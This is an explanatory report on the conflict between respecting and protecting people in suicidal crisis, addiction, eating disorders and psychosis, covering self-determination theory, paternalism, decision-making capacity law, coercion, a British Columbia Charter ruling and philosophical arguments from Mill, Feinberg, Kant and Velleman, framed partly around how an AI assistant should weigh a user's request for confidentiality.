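# Suicidal crisis, addiction, eating disorders and psychosis: when respecting a person's choice and protecting them seem to conflict

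## Why people in crisis are the hard case for autonomy support

If you are thinking about suicide or are in crisis, you can call, text or chat with the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline at any hour in the United States. You can also find free and confidential support in more than 150 countries through Find A Helpline, a directory that the International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP) recommends.

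People in mental health care have long disagreed about what to do when a person's own choice looks likely to destroy them. Clinicians mostly try to work with what a patient wants, but the law in most countries also lets them hold some patients in hospital and treat them by force. A similar disagreement now arises over AI assistants, the general-purpose chatbots in which many people confide, where no clinician is involved. Suppose a user tells an assistant that they want to die. They have told nobody else, and they ask the assistant to tell nobody. Keeping quiet respects the request but may leave the user alone with the danger, so concern for the user's welfare (how well their life goes for them, survival included) seems to give the assistant a reason to tell someone.

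### Self-determination theory and the convergence claim

In ordinary life, respecting people rarely conflicts with doing them good, and a large body of psychology helps explain why. Self-determination theory, an account of motivation developed by Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, holds that people have three basic psychological needs. Autonomy is the experience of acting willingly and endorsing what one does. Competence is feeling effective in one's surroundings, and relatedness is feeling care and connection with other people. Deci and Ryan call these needs basic because they consider them essential to psychological growth and wellbeing.

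In the theory, motivation is autonomous when people act because they value or enjoy what they are doing, and controlled when guilt, reward or punishment drives them. Autonomy in this sense differs from independence. A patient who takes a doctor's advice because it makes sense to them is acting autonomously, while a patient who refuses it because friends would sneer is not.

Other people can support or frustrate these needs. In *Interpersonal Supports for Basic Psychological Needs and Their Relations With Motivation, Well-Being*, Slemp, Field and colleagues (2024) list the elements of autonomy support: taking the other person's point of view, acknowledging their feelings, giving a meaningful reason for any request, offering choices, and letting them decide how to act on them. It also means avoiding rewards, punishments and words like "must" and "should". For the user at two in the morning,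 autonomy support would mean continuing the conversation by asking what has happened, taking the answer seriously, explaining why it might help to tell one other person, and suggesting more than one way to do it.

Some evidence suggests that it matters whether we support a person's will or leave them to themselves. *Cultural Similarities and Differences in the Association of Parental Autonomy Support* (February 2026) pooled 404 studies of young people from 53 countries. Those whose parents helped them act on their own values had fewer problems such as anxiety and depression (a correlation of −.22). The link was weaker (−.13) where parents mainly encouraged them to think and decide without help. Both correlations are small, and family life is very different from a crisis, but they suggest that autonomy support should not be treated as mere non-interference.

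This leads to what one may call the convergence claim, that supporting people's autonomy itself promotes their wellbeing, so respecting people and promoting their welfare usually require the same conduct. Slemp and colleagues tested the link in a meta-analysis, pooling earlier results from 881 samples with some 444,000 people in schools, workplaces, sport, families and health care. Autonomy support correlated at .42 with life satisfaction, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring that figure shows that a little under a fifth of the differences in life satisfaction go along with differences in support, which is a strong result for psychology. Ryan, Duineveld and Di Domenico (2023) reviewed the theory's many meta-analyses and also found strong support for its relevance to health care, work, parenting and education. *Disentangling autonomy-supportive and psychologically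 controlling parenting* (2024) found that the link between parents' autonomy support and children's wellbeing held across regions and cultures.

This is still a correlation, and it may only show that contented people see their teachers and doctors as more supportive. Richard Ryan, one of the theory's two founders, is also an author of both the 2024 meta-analysis and the 2023 review. More awkwardly for this report, Slemp and colleagues found a weaker correlation between autonomy support and people's own sense of autonomy in health care (.23, from eleven samples) than across all settings (.57). They compared samples by country, age, setting and other factors, but not by whether the people in them were in crisis.

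If supporting a user's own choice served that user at least as well as overriding it, for every user and every choice, an assistant whose sole aim was the user's welfare would never have a reason to override anyone, and the conflict in the two-in-the-morning case would be an illusion. An average across thousands of people can't establish this, because many of them may not fit it. Life satisfaction questionnaires also leave out people who have died. A single death that a brief interference would have prevented could outweigh many small gains in contentment while barely changing the average.

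One can also defend convergence without data by defining a good life as one that includes autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* points out that if a person's good includes making their own decisions, then whether interference leaves them better off is partly a question of values, which measurements of health or mood can't settle alone. This seems right, and it strengthens the case against interfering. But it doesn't show that interfering is never justified, unless one ranks autonomy above everything else, including survival.

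Respecting people's choices can still help protect them during a crisis. Knapp (2024), in *Using Self-determination Theory to Inform Interventions for Suicidal Patients*, relates the thoughts that raise the risk of suicide to the theory's three needs. Believing that others would be better off without you, or that you belong nowhere, looks like frustrated relatedness. Entrapment, the conviction that no options remain, looks like a loss of autonomy. Having repetitive thoughts you can't stop suggests a lack of competence in managing your emotions. Knapp adds that people often hide suicidal thoughts because they fear losing control, for example through a forced admission or a broken confidence. Someone who asks that nobody be told may therefore have this fear, and overriding the request would confirm it. Holmström (2020), in *Self-determination theory and the collaborative assessment and management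 of suicidality*, goes further and argues that many suicidal people make informed decisions about treatment when an empathetic clinician supports them. This is a theoretical reading of one clinical method and needs to be tested in trials.

### Soft and hard paternalism

If convergence fails for some people some of the time, someone has to decide whether to interfere with them for their own good. Philosophers call such interference paternalism. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, sets out two liberal objections to it. The practical objection is that a policy of allowing paternalism tends to do more harm than good in the long run. The other is that paternalism violates a right of autonomy, whether or not the results are good. Evidence from psychology bears on the practical objection but not on the appeal to a right. Anyone who accepts that right will want to know what others must do to respect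 it when a person is barely able to choose.

The standard example comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), in which a man starts to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought that anyone could seize him and turn him back without any real infringement of his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, Mill thought others should warn the man but not stop him, because only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. In a parenthesis, Mill made an exception for a child, a delirious person, and anyone in a state of excitement or absorption "incompatible with the full use of the reflecting faculty". Much of the later argument over psychiatric force concerns this exception.

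The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a variant of the bridge example to distinguish soft from hard paternalism. The man and the bystander share no language, so the bystander cannot tell whether the man knows about the damage. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out. Soft paternalism allows interference only when a choice is not sufficiently voluntary, or for as long as it takes to learn whether it is. If the man knows about the damage and is making an informed and voluntary choice to die, the soft paternalist has no further ground for stopping him. The hard paternalist does, because hard paternalism holds that others may sometimes protect a person even from an informed and voluntary choice.

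Feinberg, in *Legal Paternalism* (1971), gave the soft view its best-known form as a rule for the state. *Mill versus Paternalism* describes that rule as a very severe hedging of the absolute ban Mill had meant to assert, and the rule does allow a lot of intervention when people are in crisis. A stranger who meets a suicidal person knows almost nothing about how voluntary the wish to die is, and the soft rule permits them to step in while they find out. If the choice turns out to result from despair or delusion, the rule permits more. Soft and hard paternalists disagree only about people whose judgment others have examined and found sound. Clinicians examine it by assessing decision-making capacity, the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time.

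Both views have philosophical support. On Kantian views, denying adults their own decisions, even mistaken ones, treats them as means to their own good rather than as ends in themselves. A contractualist, who asks what everyone would reasonably agree to in advance, can reply that people know they are liable to depression and would accept short interventions to detect and treat it. Mill argued that no one should be allowed to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale gives up all future liberty in one act. He said this reasoning had far wider application, but did not apply it to suicide in that passage. It could be extended to suicide, since someone who dies also makes no further choices, but it would then justify stopping even a fully voluntary act, which soft paternalists oppose.

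### Four conditions and the range of coercion

Four conditions often come up as cases where the parenthesis might apply. In a suicidal crisis, a person thinks seriously about ending their life or has begun to prepare for it. The intention can rise and fade quickly, so what they do in the worst hours may go against what they want a week later.

Severe addiction is substance use that continues despite serious harm, with craving and repeated failures to stop. Many people with severe addiction want the drug and also want to stop wanting it, so it is hard to say which wish deserves respect as their own.

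Eating disorders are lasting disturbances in how a person eats and how they think about food and their body. Someone with anorexia nervosa may fully understand the medical facts and still refuse treatment, perhaps because the illness has changed what matters to them.

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, typically through delusions (fixed false beliefs) or hallucinations such as hearing voices. A person may refuse treatment because of the delusion itself, for instance if they believe the doctors are part of a plot.

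Ways of getting people in crisis to accept help range from talk to physical force. *When Treatment Pressures Become Coercive* (Hempeler and colleagues, 2024) starts from a hierarchy of pressures that George Szmukler and Paul Appelbaum described in 2008. The lowest is persuasion, which appeals to reasons. Next is interpersonal leverage, where a clinician's warmth or disappointment depends on the patient's answer, followed by inducements and then threats. All four work by influencing the patient's will. Formal coercion, which the law usually regulates, overrides the patient's will through involuntary hospitalization (holding someone in a psychiatric hospital without their consent), forced treatment, seclusion or restraint.

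Szmukler and Appelbaum count only certain threats among these pressures as coercive. They follow the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, who defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off than they ought to be if they refuse. He considers a threat coercive when it leaves the person no reasonable alternative. By this test, the same words can be a threat or an offer, depending on the patient's legal status. "Take your medication or you cannot leave" is a threat to a voluntary patient, who has a right to go, but an offer to a patient whom a court has committed for six weeks and who would get early leave in return for accepting treatment.

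Hempeler and colleagues think this misses how power works on a ward. They invent a patient, Alex, who has schizophrenia, hears voices again and wants to go home. The psychiatrist has no legal ground to keep him and only tells him that he isn't well and really ought to stay. In the first version, Alex has noticed the bench on which six people once strapped him down, and a security guard is sitting outside the door. He agrees to stay. In the second, a friendly nurse has waited with him in an ordinary doctor's room, and the psychiatrist uses the same words. On their account, a proposal is coercive when the patient justifiably believes that refusing will make things worse, whatever the clinician intends. Patients can easily form this belief. They cite a study of 100 recently admitted patients in South London, in which two thirds of the voluntary patients were unsure whether they were free to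 leave. Researchers call the degree to which a patient felt forced "perceived coercion", and it can be high even in patients who were not legally compelled.

An AI assistant cannot detain anyone, and what it can do falls mostly at the persuasive end of the ladder. But a user who believes it can call the police may hear a gentle suggestion much as Alex heard the psychiatrist's. If a user in crisis asks the assistant to do nothing, does it ever have to choose between the user's welfare and respect for the user, or do only people with the power to detain face that conflict?

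## How decision-making capacity is tested

In medicine, decision-making capacity mostly determines whether others respect a patient's choice. Doctors presume that an adult has capacity and assess it only when they have reason to doubt it. A patient who has capacity may refuse almost any treatment for a physical illness, even one that would save their life. If a patient lacks it, someone else decides, usually a relative, a doctor or a court. Psychiatry is the major exception, because many countries let doctors treat detained patients who have capacity and refuse treatment.

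### Four abilities

Most clinicians use criteria that the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso derived from legal standards and published in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988). The table compares the four abilities in these criteria with the test in the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales.

| Ability | How an assessor can test it | Nearest part of the Mental Capacity Act test |
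|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Ask the patient to explain the illness, the treatment and the alternatives in their own words | Understand the relevant information, and retain it |
| Appreciation | Ask what the patient believes is wrong with them and what will happen without treatment | No separate heading |
| Reasoning | Ask how the patient reached the decision and what makes one option better than another | Use or weigh the information |
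| Expressing a choice | Ask what the patient has decided, and see whether the answer keeps changing | Communicate the decision |

In *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment*, Appelbaum (2007) applies the criteria to a 75-year-old woman with a gangrenous foot. Her surgeon recommends amputation below the knee. She refuses, saying she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. Her doctor of 15 years has noticed that she has become increasingly confused over the past year, and she now seems depressed.

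Suppose instead that she passes three of the tests and fails one. She explains correctly that gangrene is dying tissue and that a person who keeps a gangrenous foot will probably die. She weighs life with one leg against death and says that anyone in that position should have the operation. She gives the same clear refusal every day. But she believes that the hospital has confused her with the woman in the next bed, and that her own foot only needs washing. She understands the information, reasons well from what she believes and expresses a choice, but she does not appreciate that the facts apply to her.

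Appelbaum's original patient also refuses treatment and will probably die too, but her wish to die with an intact body doesn't show that she lacks any of the four abilities. If she has all four, he would treat her as competent despite her depression and confusion.

Much of the difficulty in testing capacity in psychiatry comes from appreciation. In *Beyond Cognition*, Bursztajn, Harding and colleagues argue that patients with severe mood disorders can understand a drug's risks and benefits and still fail to appreciate the benefits. Their evidence is clinical experience and one case of pathological grief, which shows that this happens but not how often. A suicidal person who knows that most people recover from depression, but is certain that they themselves won't, would have the same gap between understanding and appreciation.

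A test of appreciation risks becoming a test of agreement with the doctor. The Ontario Superior Court (2025) addressed this risk in the case of a man who wanted to come off his psychiatric medication gradually, with medical help, and go back to it if he relapsed. The court held that appreciation means being open to the possibility of a bad outcome, so a patient can disagree with the doctor about how likely that outcome is and still have capacity.

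### What the English test adds

The Mental Capacity Act doesn't list appreciation as a separate ability, so an English assessor would have to consider the woman's belief in the mix-up as a problem with understanding, or with using and weighing information. The Act also requires the inability to result from an impairment of the mind or brain, or a disturbance in how it functions. Someone who can't weigh a decision only because a relative is bullying them doesn't lack capacity under the Act, although a court may protect them in other ways.

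Under the Act, assessors must presume capacity and must first take all practicable steps to help the person decide. They may not infer incapacity merely from an unwise decision. Each finding covers one matter at one time. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report July 2026* (2026) describes a woman, BW, whose assessor in 2023 reported separately on litigation, care and accommodation, contact with others, internet use, and money. BW lacked capacity in every area, but the assessor could not infer one finding from another.

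This means a diagnosis alone does not show that a person lacks capacity. Some cases are still hard, because a person with an addiction or anorexia may do well on every part of the test even though craving or illness drives the choice.

### How many psychiatric patients lack capacity

Grisso and Appelbaum then measured these abilities in the MacArthur Treatment Competence Study, published in 1995. They interviewed 75 hospital patients with schizophrenia, 92 with major depression and 82 with angina, a heart condition, along with comparison groups from the same communities. About half of the patients with schizophrenia showed impairment in at least one ability, compared with just under a quarter of those with depression and about an eighth of those with angina. On any single ability, only around a quarter of the schizophrenia group did badly. Different patients did badly on different abilities,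 so the number who count as incapable depends heavily on how many abilities a legal system requires.

Later reviews found a similar spread. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* describes a review of 37 studies of psychiatric patients, in which a median of 29% lacked the capacity to make treatment decisions. The middle half of the studies ranged from 22% to 44%. A second review, of 40 articles on schizophrenia and related disorders, found that a median of 48% of patients had the capacity to make medical decisions. These medians are approximate because the studies differed a lot in design and measurement.

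The first review mixed voluntary and involuntary patients, and incapacity is more common in newly admitted patients. *The capacity of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder individuals to make autonomous decisions* covers studies in which 61% to 69% of patients lacked capacity at admission under the Mental Capacity Act criteria. But it also includes a study of 131 involuntary patients, 22% of whom scored high on all four abilities. A law that presumes every detained patient lacks capacity would be wrong about at least a fifth of that group, and about more of them if a middling score is enough to show capacity.

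Incapacity is also common on ordinary medical wards. Appelbaum cites a study of 302 patients with acute medical conditions, of whom up to 48% were not competent to consent to treatment. Doctors had noticed this in only about a quarter of the patients who were not competent. A patient who quietly agrees to treatment gives doctors no reason to test their capacity, unlike a psychiatric patient who refuses it.

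Judgments of capacity are unreliable. When five physicians watched the same videotaped assessments, their agreement was 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Giving physicians specific legal criteria raised it to 0.46. Agreement is usually better with the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, a structured interview of about 20 minutes that yields a score for each ability. (Appelbaum discloses that he receives fees from sales of its manual.) But the tool has no pass mark, and different instruments classify different patients as impaired. Appelbaum advises assessing a patient at least twice, at different times, before finding them incompetent. An AI assistant that sees only a user's typed messages has much less information than these physicians had.

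### The sliding scale

The tests don't specify how well a patient must do to count as having capacity. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, two American philosophers, argued in *Deciding for Others* (1989) that no single level is right for every decision. They held that a standard of capacity has to balance respect for a patient's self-determination against protection of their wellbeing, and that protection matters more when the patient has more to lose. The required level of ability should therefore rise with the risk of the choice. They accept the odd consequence that a confused patient with a dangerous infection may be competent to accept antibiotics but not to refuse them.

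Appelbaum defends this sliding scale as sensible policy and says many experts think courts already work this way. He would require the woman with gangrene to perform relatively well, because her life depends on the decision. According to *Assisted dying requests from people in detention*, legal systems that define capacity differently tend to agree that severe and lasting interventions call for stricter requirements.

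The usual objection is that the scale lets the assessor's opinion of the outcome determine whether the patient has capacity. A doctor who thinks a refusal is a terrible mistake will rate it as risky, require more ability and then find that the patient falls short. But capacity is supposed to depend on how a person decides, not on what they choose. Mark Wicclair made this objection in the journal *Bioethics* in 1991. He argued that a risky decision isn't necessarily a difficult one, and that a patient who can weigh antibiotics well enough to accept them has already had to consider what would happen without them. If the patient's information and abilities stay the same, it is hard to see how they could lose capacity by changing their answer from yes to no. Wicclair also worried that a standard tied to risk would allow disguised paternalism.

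Brock replied that a finding of capacity is meant to settle who gets to decide, not to measure something neutrally, as one measures height. He argued that whoever sets the standard therefore has to consider what goes wrong if the patient decides badly. This seems right about how doctors and courts use the concept, but accepting it means accepting much of Wicclair's point. If the purpose of the finding is to protect people from bad outcomes, then calling someone incapable is partly a judgment that they need protecting.

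Keeping the test for capacity fixed, but requiring more certainty that a patient passes it when more is at stake, preserves much of what is attractive in the sliding scale. Let p be the probability that a patient lacks capacity, h the harm of going along with an incapable patient's choice, and w the wrong done by overriding a capable one. Overriding is better in expectation when p × h is greater than (1 − p) × w, or equivalently when p is greater than w / (w + h). If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half. If going along with an incapable patient is nine times worse, the threshold is one in ten. That would explain why a stranger may briefly stop someone in a suicidal crisis before anyone has assessed them, and the stranger doesn't have to claim that the person has failed a harder test.

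The result still depends on the assessor's values, because somebody has to choose a figure for h. People who think that capable adults have a right to refuse will also object to treating w as one more factor to trade off. The Mental Capacity Act uses a fixed threshold, requiring that incapacity be more likely than not, whatever is at stake.

The choice between these approaches matters a great deal for suicide. If the level of ability required keeps rising with the danger, a person who wants to die may never be able to show it. Soft paternalists would then permit nearly every intervention that hard paternalists do, while still claiming to respect informed and voluntary choices.

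### Why the law lets doctors treat people who can refuse

A patient with capacity can refuse an amputation but can often be given psychiatric medication against their will. According to *Ethical Issues in Clinical Decision-Making about Involuntary Psychiatric Treatment*, most countries have similar grounds for detention: the person has a severe mental disorder, and detention is needed to secure their wellbeing or safety or to protect others. A person can meet those conditions and still have capacity. In England, the Mental Health Act 1983 is separate from capacity law, and a patient detained under it may have to take medication despite passing the capacity test.

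Part of the reason is that these laws also protect other people, and someone who fully understands their situation can still be dangerous. But this can't be the whole justification, since the law doesn't generally lock up and medicate dangerous people who have no mental disorder.

Another argument for involuntary treatment is that patients held in hospital often need treatment before they can be released. In *New reforms must retain involuntary admission and treatment* (2026), the BC Schizophrenia Society, which supports families in the Canadian province of British Columbia, says that delaying treatment can mean longer detention, with more restraint and seclusion and more injuries to staff and other patients. The society says this already happens in Ontario, where capable patients can refuse treatment. Some families defend involuntary treatment from experience. In a BC Government news release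 (2025), the mother of a woman with schizophrenia credits access to involuntary treatment with helping her daughter escape psychosis.

Ontario's best-known case gives this argument some support. Scott Starson refused medication in 1998. His psychiatrists all thought he lacked capacity, but Ontario law barred them from starting treatment until the courts had settled the question. In 2003 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that he had been capable. By then he had spent years in detention without the treatment they proposed, and his condition worsened as they had predicted.

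One case doesn't show how patients with capacity who refuse treatment do on average, though, and the argument assumes that the hospital must keep detaining a person it may not treat. A legislature can avoid this by allowing detention only of people who lack capacity. The society itself recommends Saskatchewan's law, which allows involuntary admission only of patients who are not fully capable of making a treatment decision. *Ireland's Mental Health Bill 2024* proposes a different approach, in which doctors would treat a detained patient with capacity only if the patient consents. Patients who appear to lack capacity would get an immediate assessment and help with deciding, and doctors could treat them without consent only if they still could not decide. This would protect the right to refuse treatment, but it would also allow the detention without treatment that the society fears.

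### The British Columbia ruling

British Columbia gave doctors more power than any other Canadian province did. Under the central clause of the province's Mental Health Act, reproduced in the BC Supreme Court's *MacLaren v BC* (2018), detained patients were deemed to have consented to any treatment the facility's director authorized. Nobody had to assess whether patients could decide for themselves, and patients could not rely on a relative or chosen representative to decide for them.

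The Council of Canadians with Disabilities challenged this "deemed consent" in 2016, but not the province's power to detain. *Good Riddance, "Deemed Consent"*, Wipond's hostile account of the government's conduct, reports that the government introduced a bill to repeal the clause on the day closing arguments were due. The Legislative Assembly of British Columbia (2025) passed the repeal on December 2. Government lawyers argued that the power to treat came from another section anyway, and the judge found that patients were still treated the same way as before.

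The court released its decision on July 30, 2026, according to *Court finds BC's involuntary treatment approach violates the Charter*, a summary by Health Justice, which intervened in the case. *BC Supreme Court* (Mach, 2026) quotes Justice Lauren Blake's finding that the scheme gave directors "a blanket power to provide any psychiatric treatment they determine appropriate". Blake held that the scheme violated both the right to life, liberty and security of the person and the right to equality in the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. All other patients in the province could direct their own care if they were capable. Blake wrote that denying this to every involuntary patient perpetuated the stereotype that people with a mental disorder lack capacity.

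The Charter allows some limits on rights if the government can justify them. Blake accepted that the aim of getting patients the care they need was "pressing and substantial", but every other province and territory pursued it by less drastic means. According to *Significant Charter Win for the Council of Canadians with Disabilities*, by McCarthy Tétrault, the law firm that represented the council, the court also found significant harm to some patients. Patrick Williams, who led the firm's team, told Mach there was no evidence of better outcomes in British Columbia than elsewhere. Blake gave the legislature six months to write a new law.

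The ruling is narrower than some people celebrating it have suggested. It comes from the province's trial court, and the BC Schizophrenia Society quotes the judge as saying that the province "must" have involuntary admission for people who can't recognize their need for treatment. Blake rejected the presumption that all detained patients are incapable. By Wipond's account, doctors will have to assess each patient's capacity before forcing treatment on them, except in short emergencies. That fits the prevalence figures well, because many detained patients lack capacity, but detention alone doesn't show whether a particular patient does.

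### Article 12 and supported decision-making

The council won by showing that the province had skipped the capacity test, but a United Nations committee objects to the test itself. Article 12 of the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the UN adopted in 2006, recognizes that disabled people "enjoy legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". Legal capacity here means the standing to hold rights and make legally recognized decisions, which is different from being good at making decisions. The article also requires states to provide any support people need to exercise legal capacity, and to respect their "rights, will and preferences".

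In General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee that monitors the convention says that states may not take away someone's legal capacity for making poor decisions. It objects that functional tests, such as the four abilities, are applied to disabled people in a discriminatory way and presume that an assessor can accurately judge the inner workings of another mind. The committee wants to replace these tests with supported decision-making, in which people whom the person trusts help them understand the options and communicate a decision but don't decide for them. If nobody can discover what the person wants, even after significant efforts, the committee says others should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, not on their best interests. It also calls for an end to all involuntary treatment.

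Some of the evidence supports the committee's complaint. Physicians who judge capacity without clear criteria barely agree with each other, and they miss most of the patients on medical wards who lack it. But agreement improved considerably once physicians had criteria to apply, which suggests that a better test might address part of the complaint.

Many psychiatrists have rejected the committee's reading. In *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015, Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued that a complete ban on treatment without consent would undermine other rights of people with severe mental illness, including their rights to health and liberty. *"Shock tactics", ethics, and fear*, a defense of electroconvulsive therapy, similarly argues that when a patient with life-threatening depression is too ill to give informed consent, failing to use the legal power to decide for them would be unethical. George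 Szmukler, the psychiatrist who helped devise the ladder of treatment pressures, takes the charge of discrimination more seriously. He and the lawyer John Dawson proposed a single law for physical and mental illness, under which doctors could treat people without consent only if they lacked capacity. Psychiatric patients with capacity could then refuse treatment just as surgical patients can.

The two sides agree on much of what a good assessor should do. Appelbaum recommends dealing with any fever or sedation that clouds a patient's thinking, explaining things again, and bringing in a trusted friend if fear is interfering. The Mental Capacity Act requires similar help. They disagree about people for whom this help isn't enough, such as a man in acute psychosis who believes that everyone trying to help him is part of a plot. The committee would have his supporters keep trying to find out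 what he wants, without forcing treatment on him. Most psychiatrists think that this eventually means abandoning him to his delusion.

The law can also give weight to the wishes of people who fail the test. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report June 2026* (2026) describes a UK Supreme Court ruling that a person who lacks capacity to decide about their residence and care can still consent to arrangements that would otherwise deprive them of liberty. This respects what the person seems to want, but it may leave some people with less protection, because a person who counts as consenting doesn't get the legal safeguards that come with a deprivation of liberty.

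## What respect requires when judgment is impaired

When a patient lacks capacity, someone else gets to decide. That doesn't settle what the decision-maker still owes the patient, who is usually awake and objecting, and may remember it afterwards.

Ruth, a hypothetical patient, is in hospital with severe depression. She feels certain that she will never recover and that her family would be better off without her. She wants to go home tonight and says she intends to end her life. Two psychiatrists find that she understands what depression is but doesn't appreciate that her own could lift. She also makes smaller requests, that her teenage son not hear about this from a stranger and that nobody hold her down. Most people would stop Ruth from leaving. Philosophers who would also stop her disagree about what makes it permissible and whether it wrongs her.

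### Feinberg on choices that are not fully one's own

On Joel Feinberg's account, stopping Ruth doesn't wrong her, because her choice isn't fully hers. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg calls a choice fully voluntary when the person knows all the relevant facts and is free from pressure or compulsion. Misinformation, excitement, clouded judgment and faulty reasoning make a choice less voluntary. When a man's choices aren't voluntary, they are "just as alien to him as the choices of someone else", so protecting him from them resembles protecting him from another person.

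Feinberg considers a Mr. Roe, who asks his doctor for a drug that will harm him. If Roe wrongly believes the drug is harmless, the state may refuse him the drug, since he isn't choosing to be harmed. If he wants the harm for its own sake, the request is so odd that the state may presume something has impaired his judgment, though he can try to convince an official panel otherwise. If he knows the risk and thinks the pleasure is worth it, Feinberg would normally let him have it, because a state that could overrule people's philosophies of life would misuse the power. Feinberg holds that others must always presume that a wish to die is nonvoluntary until someone shows otherwise, which he thinks is sometimes possible.

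But voluntariness comes in degrees, as Feinberg stresses. In his later book *Harm to Self*, he protected any choice that was "voluntary enough", and the more harmful the choice, the more voluntary it had to be, as with the sliding scale for capacity. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, doubts that a line on such a scale can matter so much that a choice just above it must be left alone while one just below it is supposedly not the person's own. He describes a man who decides on impulse to race his car down a foggy road. The man may like being impulsive and stand by the choice even if it ends badly, so it is odd to tell him that the choice was never his. Feinberg also compared a person's right of self-rule to a nation's, but we don't think a nation loses its independence when its government acts on delusions.

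The label is also easy to abuse. Feinberg lets officials presume that a choice is nonvoluntary when no normal person would make it, and doctors have sometimes been terribly wrong about what is normal. In 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright proposed a mental illness, "drapetomania", to explain why enslaved people ran away.

Feinberg's safeguards partly answer this worry. The presumption must be rebuttable, and the stronger it is, the stricter the evidence and procedure must be. The panel may ask only whether the choice is really the person's, not whether it is wise. Even a nonvoluntary choice deserves protection from interference unless it is dangerous, so a drunk man may walk home along a safe road. Feinberg could add that any law allowing officials to intervene needs a threshold, just as marriage law needs a minimum age.

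This is a decent defense of having a line, but it doesn't show that stopping someone just below the line does them no wrong. If Ruth's wish to leave is partly her own and partly a product of the depression, there is presumably some moral objection to overriding it. Arneson argues that such objections can be outweighed, and that even a real right of autonomy can give way when the good at stake is enormous and the interference is slight. This would allow others to stop Ruth even if her choice were voluntary.

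### Kantian arguments for protecting rational nature

Kantians start from the worth of the person rather than the quality of the choice. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant held that rational beings have dignity, a worth beyond any price. He argued that someone who ends their life to escape hardship uses a person merely as a means to keeping things tolerable.

Velleman (1999), in *A Right of Self-Termination?*, defends a modern version based on the difference between what is good *for* a person and the value *in* a person. Following the philosopher Stephen Darwall, he defines your good as whatever it would be rational to want out of concern for you. It follows that your good matters only if you do. Velleman concludes that nobody can trade away their existence to gain benefits or avoid harms, because benefits and harms get their importance from the person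 they happen to. He agrees that people are usually the best judges of how well their lives are going for them, but denies that they have any special authority on whether they have worth. People who hate themselves often stop caring what happens to them, and on Velleman's view they no longer see a value they still have.

The philosopher Frances Kamm objects that someone whose whole life has become unbearable pain could reasonably "decline the honor of being a person". Velleman replies that dignity isn't an honor conferred on someone, so nobody can decline it. He adds that such pain has already destroyed much of a person's ability to choose, and he allows that hastening death may be justified where the loss can't be reversed. Ruth's case is different because depression usually lifts.

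Velleman's argument gives others a reason not to accept Ruth's judgment of herself, but not yet a reason to confine her. Velleman says he isn't sure he would forcibly stop a suicide solely because it was immoral, since the wrongness of an act doesn't automatically permit other people to prevent it. Kant also considered suicide a breach of a duty to oneself, and thought other people couldn't enforce such duties.

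Velleman's earlier *Against the Right to Die* (1992) is mainly about the effects of offering people a choice, so it doesn't fill this gap. Once a patient may choose an assisted death, staying alive also becomes a choice, and they may feel they have to justify it to relatives who bear the burden. Having the option can therefore harm even a patient who never makes a mistake. The paper's account of autonomy is more useful here. It distinguishes valuing a patient's autonomy by giving them as many options as possible from Kant's way of valuing it, which is to act only on reasons that one could share with them. By Kant's standard, a psychiatrist might respect Ruth while keeping her in hospital, provided the psychiatrist could honestly give her the reasons.

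Cholbi's *Kantian paternalism and suicide intervention* argues more directly that respect can justify force. He would let others interfere only to serve ends that the person has rationally chosen, and only when something like a mental disorder has distorted the person's reasoning about how to reach them. An ordinary mistake isn't enough, since people make those constantly and would have little freedom left if others could correct each one. Depression often qualifies because it tends to fix people's attention on present suffering and make it hard for them to imagine what they would want later, so they wrongly conclude that dying would serve what they care about. Cholbi cites estimates that between 70% and 95% of suicidal people have a mental illness, but warns that these are partly circular, because suicidal thoughts are among the criteria for diagnosis. Given those estimates and the fact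 that death is irreversible, he thinks others may generally intervene unless there is evidence that the person's reasoning is sound.

Cholbi admits that this account fails for people who no longer have any ends. His example is Maria von Herbert, who wrote to Kant in 1793 that she felt a vast emptiness inside and around her and that nothing attracted her. If she truly cared about nothing, stopping her from killing herself would not serve her ends. Cholbi finds it puzzling that his principle excludes some of the people who might benefit most from intervention. This gap may be smaller in practice, because a bystander can't tell someone with no ends from someone who has despaired of reaching them, and loss of interest in everything is a familiar symptom of depression that can pass with treatment.

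Critics also complain that Kantians value a capacity more than the person who has it. Hershenov (2016) imagines a scarce serum that could either heal adults with brain damage or turn healthy kittens into persons. Nearly everyone would give it to the adults, but this is hard to explain if dignity comes only from rational personhood, which neither the adults nor the kittens currently have.

Velleman has a reply to this. Respect, as he understands it, requires treating the people who exist as persons, not producing or preserving as much rationality as possible. He also argues in *Beyond Price* that love, not self-interest, should guide decisions about death, and people love someone in particular, not a capacity that anyone might have. This seems a good enough answer for Ruth, who is temporarily reasoning badly. It is less convincing for the people Hershenov has in mind, who have permanently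 lost the ability to reason.

### Jaworska on people who can still value things

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska focuses on people whose reasoning will not come back. She disagrees with Ronald Dworkin, who thought that carers should follow the wishes a person expressed before developing dementia. Dworkin distinguished an interest in pleasant experiences from what he called critical interests, which rest on convictions about what makes a life good. He believed that people with advanced dementia could no longer form critical interests because they had lost any sense of their life as a whole.

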